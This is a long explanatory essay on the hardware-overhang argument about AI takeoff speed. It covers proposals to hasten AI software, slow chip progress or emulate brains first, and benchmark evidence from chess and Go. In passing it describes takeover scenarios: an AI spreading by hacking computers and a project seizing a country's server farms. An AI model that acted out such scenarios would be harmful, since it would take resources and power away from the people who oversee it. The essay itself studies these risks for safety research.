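Suppose that, once general AI exists, researchers each year halve the compute that one human-level AI needs (an invented rate). Hardware still doubles every 1.5 years, so together they give a thousandfold increase in about 6 years, instead of the 15 that hardware alone would take. If the software arrives in 2030, superhuman AI follows in 2036. If it arrives in 2040, there is already enough hardware for about 100 copies, and superhuman AI follows in 2042.

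Finding the software ten years earlier now lengthens the interval from 2 years to 6, but superhuman AI also comes 6 years sooner. People have four more years with a general AI but ten fewer years before it. Whether that is better depends on how much more they can learn about safety once they have a general AI to study, and on how well they would have used those ten years.

Abundant hardware can shorten the interval even when software drives progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a self-improving AI whose developers can use its new abilities only if they have enough chips, power, cooling and data centers. The paper defines *physical headroom* as the compute that existing infrastructure supports, relative to the compute the AI requires, when the software reaches general AI. If infrastructure supports eight times the required compute, it stays ahead of the software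 throughout the example. If it supports only 0.75 times the required compute, even the first general AI is delayed until more infrastructure is built. The paper treats the added time between general and superhuman AI as a function of this headroom and of how fast compute grows, much the same quantities as in the simple formula.

### If copies do not add up

The formula also assumes that 1,000 times the hardware is 1,000 times as useful, which is hard to reconcile with Shulman and Sandberg's explanation of why the software would be late. If 10,000 people can't do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten, then many copies of a human-level AI can't simply replace time either. The bottlenecks that delay the first general AI should also slow the work of making it superhuman.

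The defense has to be that some of the hardware would be used to make an AI think faster. A single AI that thinks 1,000 times faster can have successive insights quickly, which gets around the thinking part of the bottleneck, though it would still have to wait for experiments. After the first general AI, extra hardware could run programs that do research. For most of the history of AI it ran programs that couldn't, so the weak historical link between hardware and AI performance is less of a problem for the argument.

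Diminishing returns would make the interval much longer. If the value of a group grows only with the square root of its size, a thousandfold gain takes a million copies, or 20 doublings. The longest possible interval is then 30 years, and software that arrives 15 years after the hardware still leaves an interval of 15 years. A late general AI would still have a faster takeoff than an early one, but the interval would vanish only if the software arrived several decades after the hardware.

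The formula may also overstate the interval, however, because it counts the compute of only one machine, while the 2008 essay imagined a government handing over its server farms. If the world's other computers had 100 times the power of the largest machine and were suitable for running the AI, taking them over would equal nearly seven doublings, or ten years of hardware growth. The interval might then be only 5 years, even for a general AI that arrived with no overhang on its own machine.

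### Computing overhang

Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, give this argument as one reason to expect a rapid transition after human-level AI. They report that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck, and cite Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion that there may be enough hardware to run AIs far faster than people by the time the software is ready.

They also describe owners buying computing power for more copies until the work of one more AI was worth less than the compute needed to run it. This would put an economic limit on the overhang, because each additional copy would probably do less valuable work than the last, while demand for computers would raise their price. An AI that spread by hacking computers, the other way Salamon and Bostrom mention, would not face this limit.

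The best-known version of this argument is in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014), a short article for general readers. They argue that if computing power kept doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence proved "fiendishly difficult" to find, the result could be a hardware overhang, which they call a *computing overhang*. AIs might then quickly outnumber humans and think thousands or millions of times faster.

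The same hardware can't provide both of these possibilities at once. A computer that can run a million AIs at human speed might at best run one of them a million times faster instead. Going from one human-level AI to about 8 billion would also take 33 doublings, or nearly 50 years at 18 months each. If the world's computers together had 1,000 times the compute of the first machine, it would still take about 35 years. So an AI population larger than humanity would need either an exceptionally late breakthrough or a human-level AI that ran on much less hardware than the first machines provided.

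Muehlhauser and Bostrom distinguish the overhang from *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at improving it. Either alone could make the transition sudden. An overhang would multiply the number of human-level AIs even if none of them could improve its own software, so skeptics about self-improvement can still worry about a short interval.

A sudden jump could also happen without a long wait. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) list a conceptual breakthrough that lets general AI run on far less hardware among the possible causes. An insight that cut the hardware requirement by a factor of 1,000 overnight would create the same overhang as 15 years of doubling. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) also includes abundant hardware among the causes of a *hard takeoff*, one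 too fast for people to intervene. It cites both Shulman and Sandberg and a 2012 paper by Goertzel and Pitt for the idea that an earlier start makes a softer takeoff more likely, partly because hardware and programming languages would be less advanced.

### Weaker AIs would arrive first

All these versions assume that people either have the software or lack it. Real software usually improves step by step, and weaker AIs could use the spare hardware long before the first general one exists. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts' 2018 review of reasons to expect a sudden jump, makes this its main objection to the argument from copying. Almost every product takes much more effort to develop than to reproduce, and with software the difference is extreme. Yet a new audio player that spreads to millions of computers changes little, because it replaces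 players that were only slightly worse.

A late takeoff can also be fairly smooth if software improves gradually. Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a human-level AI every 18 months, while hardware doubles in the same time. The first general AI appears when the largest machine can run one copy, whether that happens in 2030 or 2080. If both trends continue, the number of copies then doubles every nine months and reaches 1,000 after 7.5 years. The interval shrinks only if software improves suddenly, and a larger jump shrinks it more.

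This example assumes that developers can make up for weak software with more hardware, so that they reach human level by using all the hardware they have. If a single AI can't make good use of extra hardware, the first general AI might run in many copies from the start, but so would the slightly weaker AI before it.

The best reply is still that the last step might be a large one, with no intermediate system to use up the hardware gradually. AI Impacts accepts part of this. If someone had found the software for human-level AI in 2018, it would have been far better than the software the world's computers were running, and it might have spread quickly. But the discovery itself would already have been a huge jump in software. The review concludes that copying can amplify such a jump, but that it is hard to see how copying could cause one.

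In the basic example above, an insight would have to be worth 15 years of hardware progress to remove the interval completely. Jumps that large seem to be rare. AI Impacts had verified only about five cases in the history of technology in which a single advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, although it knew of several other likely ones and had not finished looking. Smaller jumps are more common, and one worth five years would still shorten the interval by a third.

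Some people think intelligence is a special case because it may depend on one simple algorithm. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused jumps like this. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that intelligence probably has thresholds. Intelligence rose gradually from chimpanzee level to human level, yet the consequences were enormous. A similar threshold in AI could make a small improvement in software matter as much as a great discovery.

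AI Impacts also doubted this comparison. Evolution did not select for science or engineering, so it may have passed over designs that were almost as good at them as humans. AI developers do aim for those abilities, and would probably build the almost-human versions first. The systems of the 2020s support this view, since AI that falls short of general intelligence already does much research and programming on very large numbers of chips. A final insight could still let the same chips run something far more capable. But people would have lived for years with AIs that were nearly general, and some of the preparation that Shulman and Sandberg hoped to fit into the interval could happen before it began.

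## 2010 to 2014: hasten AI software, slow down chips, or emulate brains first

Shulman and Sandberg feared that researchers would find the software for general AI late, when the world already had enough hardware to run a huge number of copies. Between 2010 and 2014, people who took this danger seriously discussed three ways to avoid it. Developers could find the software sooner, governments could slow the growth of computing power, or scientists could copy human brains into computers before anyone designed an AI.

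Sandberg raised all three ideas in *Why early singularities are softer* and saw problems with each. Finding the software early would presumably be very hard, since somebody would already have done it if it were easy. Slowing Moore's law would mean giving up cheaper computers to guard against a breakthrough that few people would expect after decades of disappointment. Sandberg was more hopeful about emulating brains, because better scanning and neuroscience would speed that up right away, but acknowledged that the neuroscience might stall too.

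### Hasten the software

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) suggests nine ways to make an open-source general AI more likely to act for human benefit. The ninth recommendation is to develop advanced AI "sooner not later." Goertzel and Pitt had an interest in this conclusion because they were trying to build such an AI themselves, a system named OpenCog.

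Goertzel and Pitt argue that the same ideas would take less time to turn into a working AI in 2022 than in 2012, and less again in 2032, because computers, programming languages and algorithms keep improving. For example, an experiment that took a month in 2012 would take about seven hours in 2022 and four minutes in 2032, if it could make full use of computers that doubled in power every 18 months. Goertzel and Pitt wanted the ethics of AI to advance together with the software. At each stage, people would revise their theories based on what the latest systems did, and then revise the designs. In 2012 AI was progressing slowly enough for the theory to keep up easily, and they wanted to do as much of the work as possible while that was still true.

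Shulman and Sandberg had worried about how many copies of an AI could run once it existed. Goertzel and Pitt were more concerned with how fast an AI could be built and who would build it. They feared that abundant computing power would let groups with little interest in ethics "rush ahead with brute force approaches."

They also thought a ban on general AI would fail. Until some dramatic achievement convinced the public that human-level AI was close, governments would have no clear way to tell general AI apart from search engines and trading programs, which nobody would agree to give up. Afterwards, the benefits would be so obvious that some countries would press on, and they could hide AI research much more easily than nuclear tests. Such a ban might even be worse than none, because the countries that broke it might care less about safety.

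The main objection to hastening AI is that it leaves less time to prepare. Goertzel and Pitt could reply that little research would have been done in the lost years. Hardly anyone was studying the ethics of general AI in 2012, and they expected funding for it to come only when AI became more impressive. If so, hastening AI also hastens safety research. This argument is reasonable when the field is tiny, but it weakens as more people work on safety, because each lost year then means more lost research. In 2023, when far more people were working on safety, OpenAI nevertheless gave a similar argument for building general AI early.

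Careless groups can use published software too. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that somebody could build something dangerous from an open project's code, but they are somewhat reassured that terrorists have rarely been able to turn public knowledge into advanced technology. A rich company or government in a hurry would be able to do so. If a careful group publishes a slow general AI in 2025, a careless one can run the same program on the much faster computers of 2035. The early start then helps only if the careful group has learned how to make the AI safe by that time and the careless group applies those lessons.

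### Slow the hardware

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded for several reasons that faster hardware progress is probably bad for the world, according to *Superintelligence 27*, the reading-group guide to this part of the book.

Better hardware brings general AI forward and leaves less time to prepare for it. It also lets developers succeed with less understanding, because hardware and software can partly replace each other. A developer with a thousand times the computing power can get the same result from a much cruder program, perhaps one that finds solutions by trial and error and that nobody can explain. Better hardware also helps small projects compete with large ones, and Bostrom expected small projects to care less about safety. Finally, better hardware means a larger overhang and a faster takeoff, so people have less opportunity to respond during it and less chance of limiting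 how much hardware an AI can reach.

Bostrom did see one advantage in a fast takeoff, because it makes a single project more likely to get far enough ahead to become a *singleton*, a power that makes the most important decisions for the whole world. He thought several competing powers would probably be worse. Many people would be more afraid of a singleton, and for them the greater chance of one is another reason to want slower hardware.

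The conclusion also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom reached it from an "impersonal" point of view, which includes everyone who might ever live. People who care only about those alive today have more reason to hurry, since most of us will die within a century unless new technology prevents it. The guide points out that even they should become cautious once such technology seems within reach, because people alive today would then have very long lives to lose.

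#### Risks of waiting

The guide also records two objections from Kenzi Amodei. Amodei uses the *Great Filter* argument to question Bostrom's belief that humanity runs little risk by staying as it is for a while, compared with the risk of the transition to superhuman AI. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of a civilization that has spread through space, so something must stop almost all of those stars from producing one. If the obstacle lies ahead of us, it is probably not AI, because an AI that destroyed its makers and spread through space would be as visible as a civilization that did so. We should therefore worry more about other dangers, including ones nobody has thought of, and slower hardware would leave us exposed to them for longer.

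This is weak evidence. The obstacle may lie in the past, for instance if life hardly ever begins, and one reader of the guide objected that an AI could destroy a civilization without leaving its planet. But the general point doesn't depend on the Great Filter. If other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending civilization each year (an invented figure), a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, and is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that. At 1% a year, the delay adds almost ten points and is much harder to justify.

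Amodei's other objection is that we are in a poor position to judge whether we have already had most of the benefits of better computers. Hardware progress gave us the internet, which helped bring together the people who study AI risk. Bostrom thought the hardware of 2014 was already good enough for most such purposes. Amodei replies that people in the 1800s probably felt they had enough machines, and people in the 1960s enough computing power, but nobody could have predicted most of the benefits that followed.

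#### Whether governments could do it

In the 2012 essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, the writer Gwern asks whether governments could slow hardware progress by regulating chip factories. An international body such as the UN Security Council might first withhold research subsidies, then impose regulation and penalties.

Gwern thought this might work because so few companies make advanced chips. At the time, fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's manufacturing. About 20 could make an older generation of chips, but only five could make the newest. A single factory cost $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and the cost was still rising. Companies could not easily escape regulation by moving to many small factories. Chips are cheap only when a factory makes them in huge numbers, so the move would raise prices and slow progress, as the regulators intended.

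This partly answers Goertzel and Pitt's case against bans. A government can't see whether a programmer is working on general AI, but it would almost certainly notice a building that covers a million square feet and uses more than 50 megawatts of power.

Moore's law had held for more than 60 years, which is an obvious reason to doubt that it could be stopped. Gwern replies that nobody had seriously tried to stop it, and that governments had instead paid to speed it up. States have abandoned valuable technologies before, as when Ming China ended its great ocean voyages and Tokugawa Japan suppressed firearms. But each of those governments was deciding only for its own country, whereas slowing chip progress would require an agreement among rivals who all want better computers.

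Slowing chip progress would also make processors more expensive, which would hurt poor countries most. Gwern notes that any delay in economic growth leads to deaths, because poverty kills. Gwern writes that only a very solid argument would justify this, and does not try to supply one.

A slowdown would also be hard to time. It doesn't remove existing chips, so it does the most good if it begins before computers are powerful enough for general AI, and nobody knows how powerful that is. Recent proposals to limit chips for AI have the same problem, and far more chips now exist.

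### Faster software or slower chips

Both strategies shrink the overhang, but they have different effects on the time before the first general AI. The following example uses invented dates and the same simple model of the interval as before, in which hardware alone turns general AI into superhuman AI. Suppose that in 2015 computers are ten doublings short of running one general AI, that superhuman AI takes another ten, that computing power doubles every 18 months, and that researchers will find the software for general AI in 2040.

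| | First general AI | Superhuman AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2040 | 2045 | 5 years |
| Software arrives five years sooner | 2035 | 2045 | 10 years |
| Chips double every two years | 2040 | 2055 | 15 years |
| Chips double every two years, and this delays the software by five years | 2045 | 2055 | 10 years |

Hastening the software brings the first general AI five years sooner without changing when superhuman AI arrives, so the interval between them grows by five years. Slowing chips delays superhuman AI by ten years. If researchers need good hardware to find the software, as Moravec believed, some of that delay comes before the first general AI, and only the rest lengthens the interval.

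Slowing down chips also depends less on a correct forecast than hastening the software does. If the hardware for superhuman AI would still be ready before the software, hastening the software only makes AI arrive sooner, but slower chips still help. If researchers find the software in 2050, slower chips leave an interval of five years instead of none. If they find it in 2025, finding it even sooner changes nothing, because no computer can run it until 2030. Slower chips would delay the first general AI until 2035 and lengthen the interval from 15 years to 20.

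So in this model, slowing down chips never reduces the time available before or after the first general AI, while hastening software can. But hastening software is much easier to try, because a single research group can work on it without anyone's permission and without making computers more expensive for everyone else.

If AIs can improve their own software quickly, both strategies lengthen the interval by less, and hastening the software also brings superhuman AI closer.

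### Emulate brains first

The third strategy is *whole brain emulation*, the technology in Shulman's 2008 model. To copy a person's brain into software, scientists would need to understand only how its parts work and connect, not how intelligence works in general.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, lists three requirements for emulation: scans with enough detail, a way to turn them into a model, and enough computing power to run it. Bostrom thought steady progress could supply all three by very roughly the middle of the century.

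Others disagreed. The physicist Richard Jones argued that an emulation would have to simulate individual molecules, which would make the project infeasible. When Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked AI researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 46% of respondents from conferences on general AI included brain emulation, but none of the respondents from among AI's 100 most cited authors did.

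#### Which technology comes last

How suddenly emulations would change the world depends on which of the three technologies is ready last.

If computing power is the last requirement for brain emulation to be met, people will see emulation coming. Scientists will already have emulated the brains of small animals and will be waiting for computers large enough for a human brain. The first human emulation will need an enormous machine, so only a few human emulations can run at first.

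If modeling is the last obstacle, there may be almost no warning. Scientists might have detailed scans and powerful computers for decades without getting a brain model to work, and most people might stop paying attention. Once someone finds the missing piece, the computers can run thousands or millions of copies. One reason to expect such a jump, according to the guide's author, is that an emulation takes over a finished design from evolution and isn't useful until the model works, whereas engineers normally improve a technology step by step.

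If scanning comes last, there can be plenty of spare computing power, and the first scans may cover only a few people, in which case most emulations would be copies of those few.

The 2008 debate later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) shows how much depends on this order. Hanson imagined a gradual change. The first emulations would cost far more to run than a human worker's wages, and the race to make them cheaper would attract huge investment. Because information leaks between competitors, the leading project would probably be at most about a year ahead, and customers and regulators would need months or years to accept the new workers.

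In a guest post for the debate, the economist James Miller described what a very early emulation might look like. In his example, a group has $300 million to spend and needs only a thousand hours of computing to prove that its emulation works. By renting computers instead of buying them, it could use about $3 billion worth of hardware for that time. Even then, the emulation might think at only a tenth of human speed.

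Sandberg later estimated that emulations would start to compete with human workers when each one needed about $1 million of hardware. Hardware would have to improve 30,000-fold before Miller's slow emulation could run at full speed on a machine at that price. That is almost 15 doublings, or 22 years if each takes 18 months. The easy early gains in efficiency that Hanson expected would shorten the wait, to about seven years if they made the emulation a thousand times more efficient.

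Miller didn't expect people to use the warning well. Once everyone could see that cheap emulations were coming, governments might spend trillions of dollars to build them first. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly and safely, but each would gain by rushing, no matter what the other did.

Shulman replied to Hanson that a project could run copies of its own engineers on a country's server farms, which implies a much faster change. Companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months. If a project's emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, each could do 83 years of work in one month. Hanson answered that the project would lose the rent it could have charged customers for the same emulations. Shulman thought the project would still gain more by keeping them, since nobody else would have the design until sales began.

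Much of this disagreement is about hardware. If computing power is the last thing to arrive, the leading project can't run many emulations or run them very fast, so a year's lead gives it about a year of extra research. The same lead might give it centuries of research if the modeling is finished last, because there would already be enough computing power to run many emulations at high speed.

#### Sandberg's forecast

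Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate whether computing, scanning or neuroscience would be the last technology ready for brain emulation. The model generates 100,000 possible futures with random values for how much detail an emulation needs, how fast computers improve, the budget (between $1 million and $1 billion), and how long the scanning and neuroscience take. Emulation arrives when all three technologies are ready.

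Among the modeled futures where emulation arrived, half had it by 2064 and only 2.4% had it before 2040. Computing power came last in 56%, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When Sandberg used a different set of historical data on computer performance, computing power came last in only 32% and neuroscience in 51%. Changing that one input therefore raises the chance that emulation arrives with hardware to spare from 43% to 68%. Sandberg acknowledges that most of the other inputs are his own guesses, so the model can't establish which technology will come last, but it does show that we can't count on it being computing power.

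The possible overhang could be very large. When computing power was the last requirement to be met, $1 million could pay for at most one emulation, and sometimes for only a thousandth of one. In the other cases it could pay for far more. The most typical futures stayed below 1,000 emulations, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10^16. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the extremes. But even at 1,000 emulations per $1 million, the hardware to emulate a skilled worker would cost $1,000.

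Energy might slow the spread of emulations even when there are enough chips. In most of these futures, an emulation used far more power than a living brain, and in some, a single emulation used more than the world's current electricity production. Sandberg expected this to matter most for early emulations that had to wait for hardware, which would be scarce anyway.

#### The case for going first

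In 2010, Sandberg argued for emulation partly because work on scanning and neuroscience could start immediately. If that work finished before computers were powerful enough, he argued, the change would be gradual because it would depend on hardware progress. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a paper by Peter Eckersley and Sandberg, likewise concludes that emulation is probably safer if it happens sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

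An early date alone doesn't guarantee this. In Sandberg's model, the futures in which hardware came last tended to be the later ones. One reason is that if brains turn out to be easy to simulate, computers would be ready early, and emulation could arrive early with a large overhang. But the argument relies only on the fact that finishing the neuroscience sooner leaves less time for spare hardware to build up, however much computing power a brain needs.

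Sandberg also thought emulations would be easier to keep friendly than AIs, because emulations begin as people. Bostrom was less sure, because an emulation might be accurate enough to do paid work but not to preserve a person's values, and human values are not always good. We know how people behave, but not how they would behave after engineers had modified their brains. AI designers could at least try to make a system that people can understand.

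Competition might change the emulations too. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes owners who save a copy of an emulation at its most alert, use new copies for short tasks, and delete each one when its task is done. The owners can also try thousands of changes to the emulation's training or brain and keep only the most productive result. Emulations that accept this treatment would do more work for the same money and could drive out those that don't. Emulations that began with ordinary human values might not keep them for long under these conditions. The economy might also double every few weeks, which would not be a slow takeoff for the people living through it.

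Shulman saw a possible benefit in the same technology. Groups of identical copies with stable and well-tested motives could inspect rival countries and enforce agreements that nobody could enforce today, including agreements to restrict dangerous research.

#### A second transition

Bostrom had two larger worries about putting emulation first. One was that research on brains might lead to *neuromorphic* AI, which *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) defines as AI based loosely on the principles of the human brain. Scientists might learn enough to build something intelligent without learning enough to copy a person, and the result need not have human values. Bostrom thought this would probably be bad. Sandberg had welcomed the possibility that emulation research would lead to AI, because that AI would come early, while hardware was still limited.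 They disagree mainly because Sandberg was thinking of how fast a new AI could multiply, while Bostrom was thinking of whether anyone would understand it.

The other worry is that emulation only postpones the problem. Someone would probably still build a superhuman AI later, so the world would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of disaster and that the change to emulations carries 10%. If the later change to AI carries 15%, the combined risk is 23.5%, which is worse than going straight to AI. The second transition would have to carry a risk of about 11% or less for the detour to be worthwhile. (All these figures are invented.)

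The second transition might be safer than the first. Fast and numerous emulations would be closer to the new AI in speed and ability than we are, so its arrival would be less of a shock and they might control it more easily. If they were also smarter than us, they might solve problems we can't. The group that first developed emulations might have a long enough lead to build AI without racing anyone. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk was unclear. Emulating brains first looks best to people who doubt that ordinary humans can learn to control AI, and who expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time anyway.

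Putting emulation first also conflicts with slowing down chips, because emulation probably needs far more computing power than an efficient AI would. Gwern's essay gives estimates from 10^18 to 10^43 operations a second, and concludes that slower hardware would make emulation less likely to come before AI. Anyone who wants emulation first should therefore want chips to keep improving while AI software is delayed.

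As of 2026, AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, while nobody has emulated a human brain. If emulation is unlikely before 2040, governments would have to hold back AI for well over a decade to let emulation come first, and the hardware that makes a late AI dangerous would continue to accumulate during that time.

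## 1997 to 2026: how long machines took to pass the best humans

The early arguments about the interval relied mostly on invented numbers, because nobody had seen a general AI become superhuman. But machines have passed the best humans at several single tasks, and we know roughly how long that took. Researchers can also run new chess programs on old computers and old programs on new ones, which helps separate the effects of hardware and software.

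### Crossing the human range

Machines have sometimes seemed to overtake humans suddenly. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Six months earlier, according to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), no Go program had ever won a fair game against a professional.

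This seemed to fit Yudkowsky's view that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a person. If so, an AI that took decades to reach the level of an ordinary person might pass Einstein soon after. Katja Grace of AI Impacts looked at longer records and found that machines usually took decades to cross the human range.

In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace measures progress with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player with a lead of *D* rating points should average

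$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

points per game. A lead of 100 gives a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Beginners have a rating of about 800, and the highest any human has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The first complete chess program, from around 1957, apparently played at about 800 already. A program called Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, so the crossing took about 49 years.

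Grace doesn't count Deep Blue's victory as the end of the crossing, because a player can win a match without being stronger overall. Counting it would shorten the crossing to 40 years. The starting date is less certain, because the rating of 800 comes from an unsourced chart by Moravec, and another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950.

By July 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558. So programs gained about 43 points a year on the way from beginner to champion, and about 47 a year after that. Ratings from games between computers aren't strictly comparable with human ones, but there is no sign that progress sped up or stalled at human level. Progress in general AI might differ, because a general AI, unlike a chess program, could help build its successor.

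AI Impacts did the same for other tasks, including playing Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and classifying photographs in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). It also covered draughts and the video game StarCraft.

| Task | Range crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
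| English draughts | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Image recognition | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

### Why the times differ so much

Human skill varies much less on the image test than in the games. A program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows, and its score is how often one of them is right. Most adults can recognize most objects without training, so practice adds little, whereas chess champions have practiced for many years.

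Programs also reach the lower end of the human range at different stages of their development. Image programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained human and then only 3 more to match a trained one. Chess programs played like human beginners as soon as they could play at all. Getting from the first programs to the level of the best humans took at least 17 years for images and about 49 for chess, a smaller difference than the table suggests.

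Hardware may explain some of the rest. Image programs crossed the range of human performance between about 2012 and 2015, when developers were moving neural networks to graphics chips. If the programs' compute grew fourfold a year, as it has in the largest training runs since then, it grew 64-fold in three years. The same growth would have taken nine years at one doubling every 18 months.

The time programs took to go from beginner to superhuman is probably the wrong estimate of the time between the first general AI and superhuman AI, since the first general AI will be at least as capable as a typical person. At 43 rating points a year, a chess program would take 33 years to pass the best humans if it started at the level of an average player (about 1500), and 16 years if it started at the level of a professional (about 2200). The starting level matters even more in Go, where programs improved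 fairly gradually for decades before AlphaGo but took only six months to get from the first win over a professional to the win over Lee Sedol.

A superhuman AI has to be far better than the best human, so the time it takes to match that human is only part of the interval.

### A modern chess program on old computers

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on the web forum LessWrong, tested how well a modern chess program would have played on older computers. It used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs that choose moves by searching through possible continuations, and imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine in each game. Stockfish then played about 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and older programs, which gave it a rating at each speed. Old speed tests linked each speed to a processor and its release year, to within about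 two years.

Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating of 2850 with 68 million instructions a second, slightly fewer than the 70 million a 486 desktop computer could do in 1994. Three years later, Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov. At its widest, the gap between Stockfish and the programs people had at the time was slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The gap was smaller on the oldest machines, because no program can do much with so little computing power.

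The results also show how much a champion-level program gains from faster hardware alone. Stockfish's rating rose from 2850 on the 1994 computer to about 3400 on a 2019 computer that was about 1,500 times as fast. By the Elo formula, the faster version would score about 96% against the slower one. So in chess, roughly the same thousandfold increase in compute as in the earlier examples was enough to take a program from champion level to far beyond any human, with no change to the software. Desktop computers took 25 years to improve that much.

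Chess programs benefit unusually from faster hardware, though, because they can always use more speed to search further ahead. Even in chess, the returns diminish. When the computer scientist Ken Thompson tested the chess machine Belle in the late 1970s, each doubling of speed added about 100 rating points. Stockfish gained about half that per doubling across hardware speeds from 1994 to 2019.

Chess had a hardware overhang in the sense that desktop computers could have played at champion level years before they did. But those computers were already running the best chess programs available, and ratings rose gradually as hardware and software improved. Stockfish replaced programs that were only slightly weaker. This supports the objection that weaker AIs will use up spare hardware before the first general AI can. Ratings would have jumped suddenly only if people had owned fast computers for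 years without any program that could play chess reasonably well.

A 1994 computer had enough power to run Stockfish, but that doesn't mean somebody could have written it then. Its developers choose improvements by playing enormous numbers of test games, which would have been impossible on the computers of that time.

Neural networks may benefit less from old hardware. The experimenter found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses one, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000. An older machine might not be able to run a large network at all. If the first general AI needs a new kind of chip, computers without it won't add to the overhang until factories have made more of those chips.

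### How much of the progress came from software

Christiano suggested the opposite experiment, running an old program on a new computer. The same LessWrong contributor tried this in 2021, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish, so the result couldn't show how much stronger Stockfish was.

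Two versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021 made a better comparison. The older one needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, a good desktop processor became eight times as fast. If a doubling of compute is worth the same whether it comes from hardware or software, then software's share of the progress was

$$\frac{\log_2 32}{\log_2 32+\log_2 8}=\frac{5}{5+3}\approx 63\%$$

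The experimenter also measured the ratings directly and attributed 50% to 70% of the total gain to software, depending on which rating list was used for the total. All the games were very fast, so software's share might be different in slow games.

The figures for other fields are somewhat lower. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that software had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware, or a third to a half of the total improvement. Improvement was mostly gradual, which is again evidence against sudden jumps. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes half or more of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power.

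We shouldn't expect the ratio of gains from algorithms to gains from hardware to be the same for every task, and general AI may differ from chess. A council of advisers to the US president concluded that better algorithms had contributed far more than faster processors, but *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) points out that the council's evidence came from a single kind of program, used to solve systems of linear equations.

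### Software gains that need more hardware

These shares treat hardware and software as separate inputs, which they often aren't. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* counts the algorithm changes needed to use faster computers as part of hardware's share, but someone else could reasonably count them as software.

The same problem is larger for language models. An earlier estimate put their algorithmic progress over ten years at more than 10,000-fold, while the compute developers used grew 10-million-fold. That is about 2.5-fold a year for algorithms and 5-fold a year for compute.

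*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that improvements that work equally well at every scale explain only a minor part of this gain. It identifies two important changes that helped large training runs more than small ones. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, and they changed how they divided compute between larger models and more data. The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on which old method is used for comparison.

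Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem using mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. In Davidson's made-up example, the design improves efficiency by only 10% in a training run of 10^20 operations, but fourfold in one of 10^25. If a company discovers it while its runs are small and measures the gain after they have grown, some of what looks like software progress is due to hardware. AIs that had to improve their own software on a fixed number of chips would get less from the same idea.

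The bias is smaller if companies measure often. In another of Davidson's examples, a company triples its training compute in a year, and its new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. They are 2.5 times as efficient when tested at the previous year's scale. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare methods every few months, and compute grows less in that time than in a year, so the correction is probably small.

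Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the sources of progress by training small models on every combination of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year, well below Epoch AI's estimate of about 3 times a year. One likely reason for the gap is that their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, too few for ideas that need scale to help much.

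Patel and Han think research on model design mattered mainly because it made much larger training runs possible, by preventing failures that appear only at that size. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor data too. So small experiments can underestimate progress in model design and overestimate progress in data selection.

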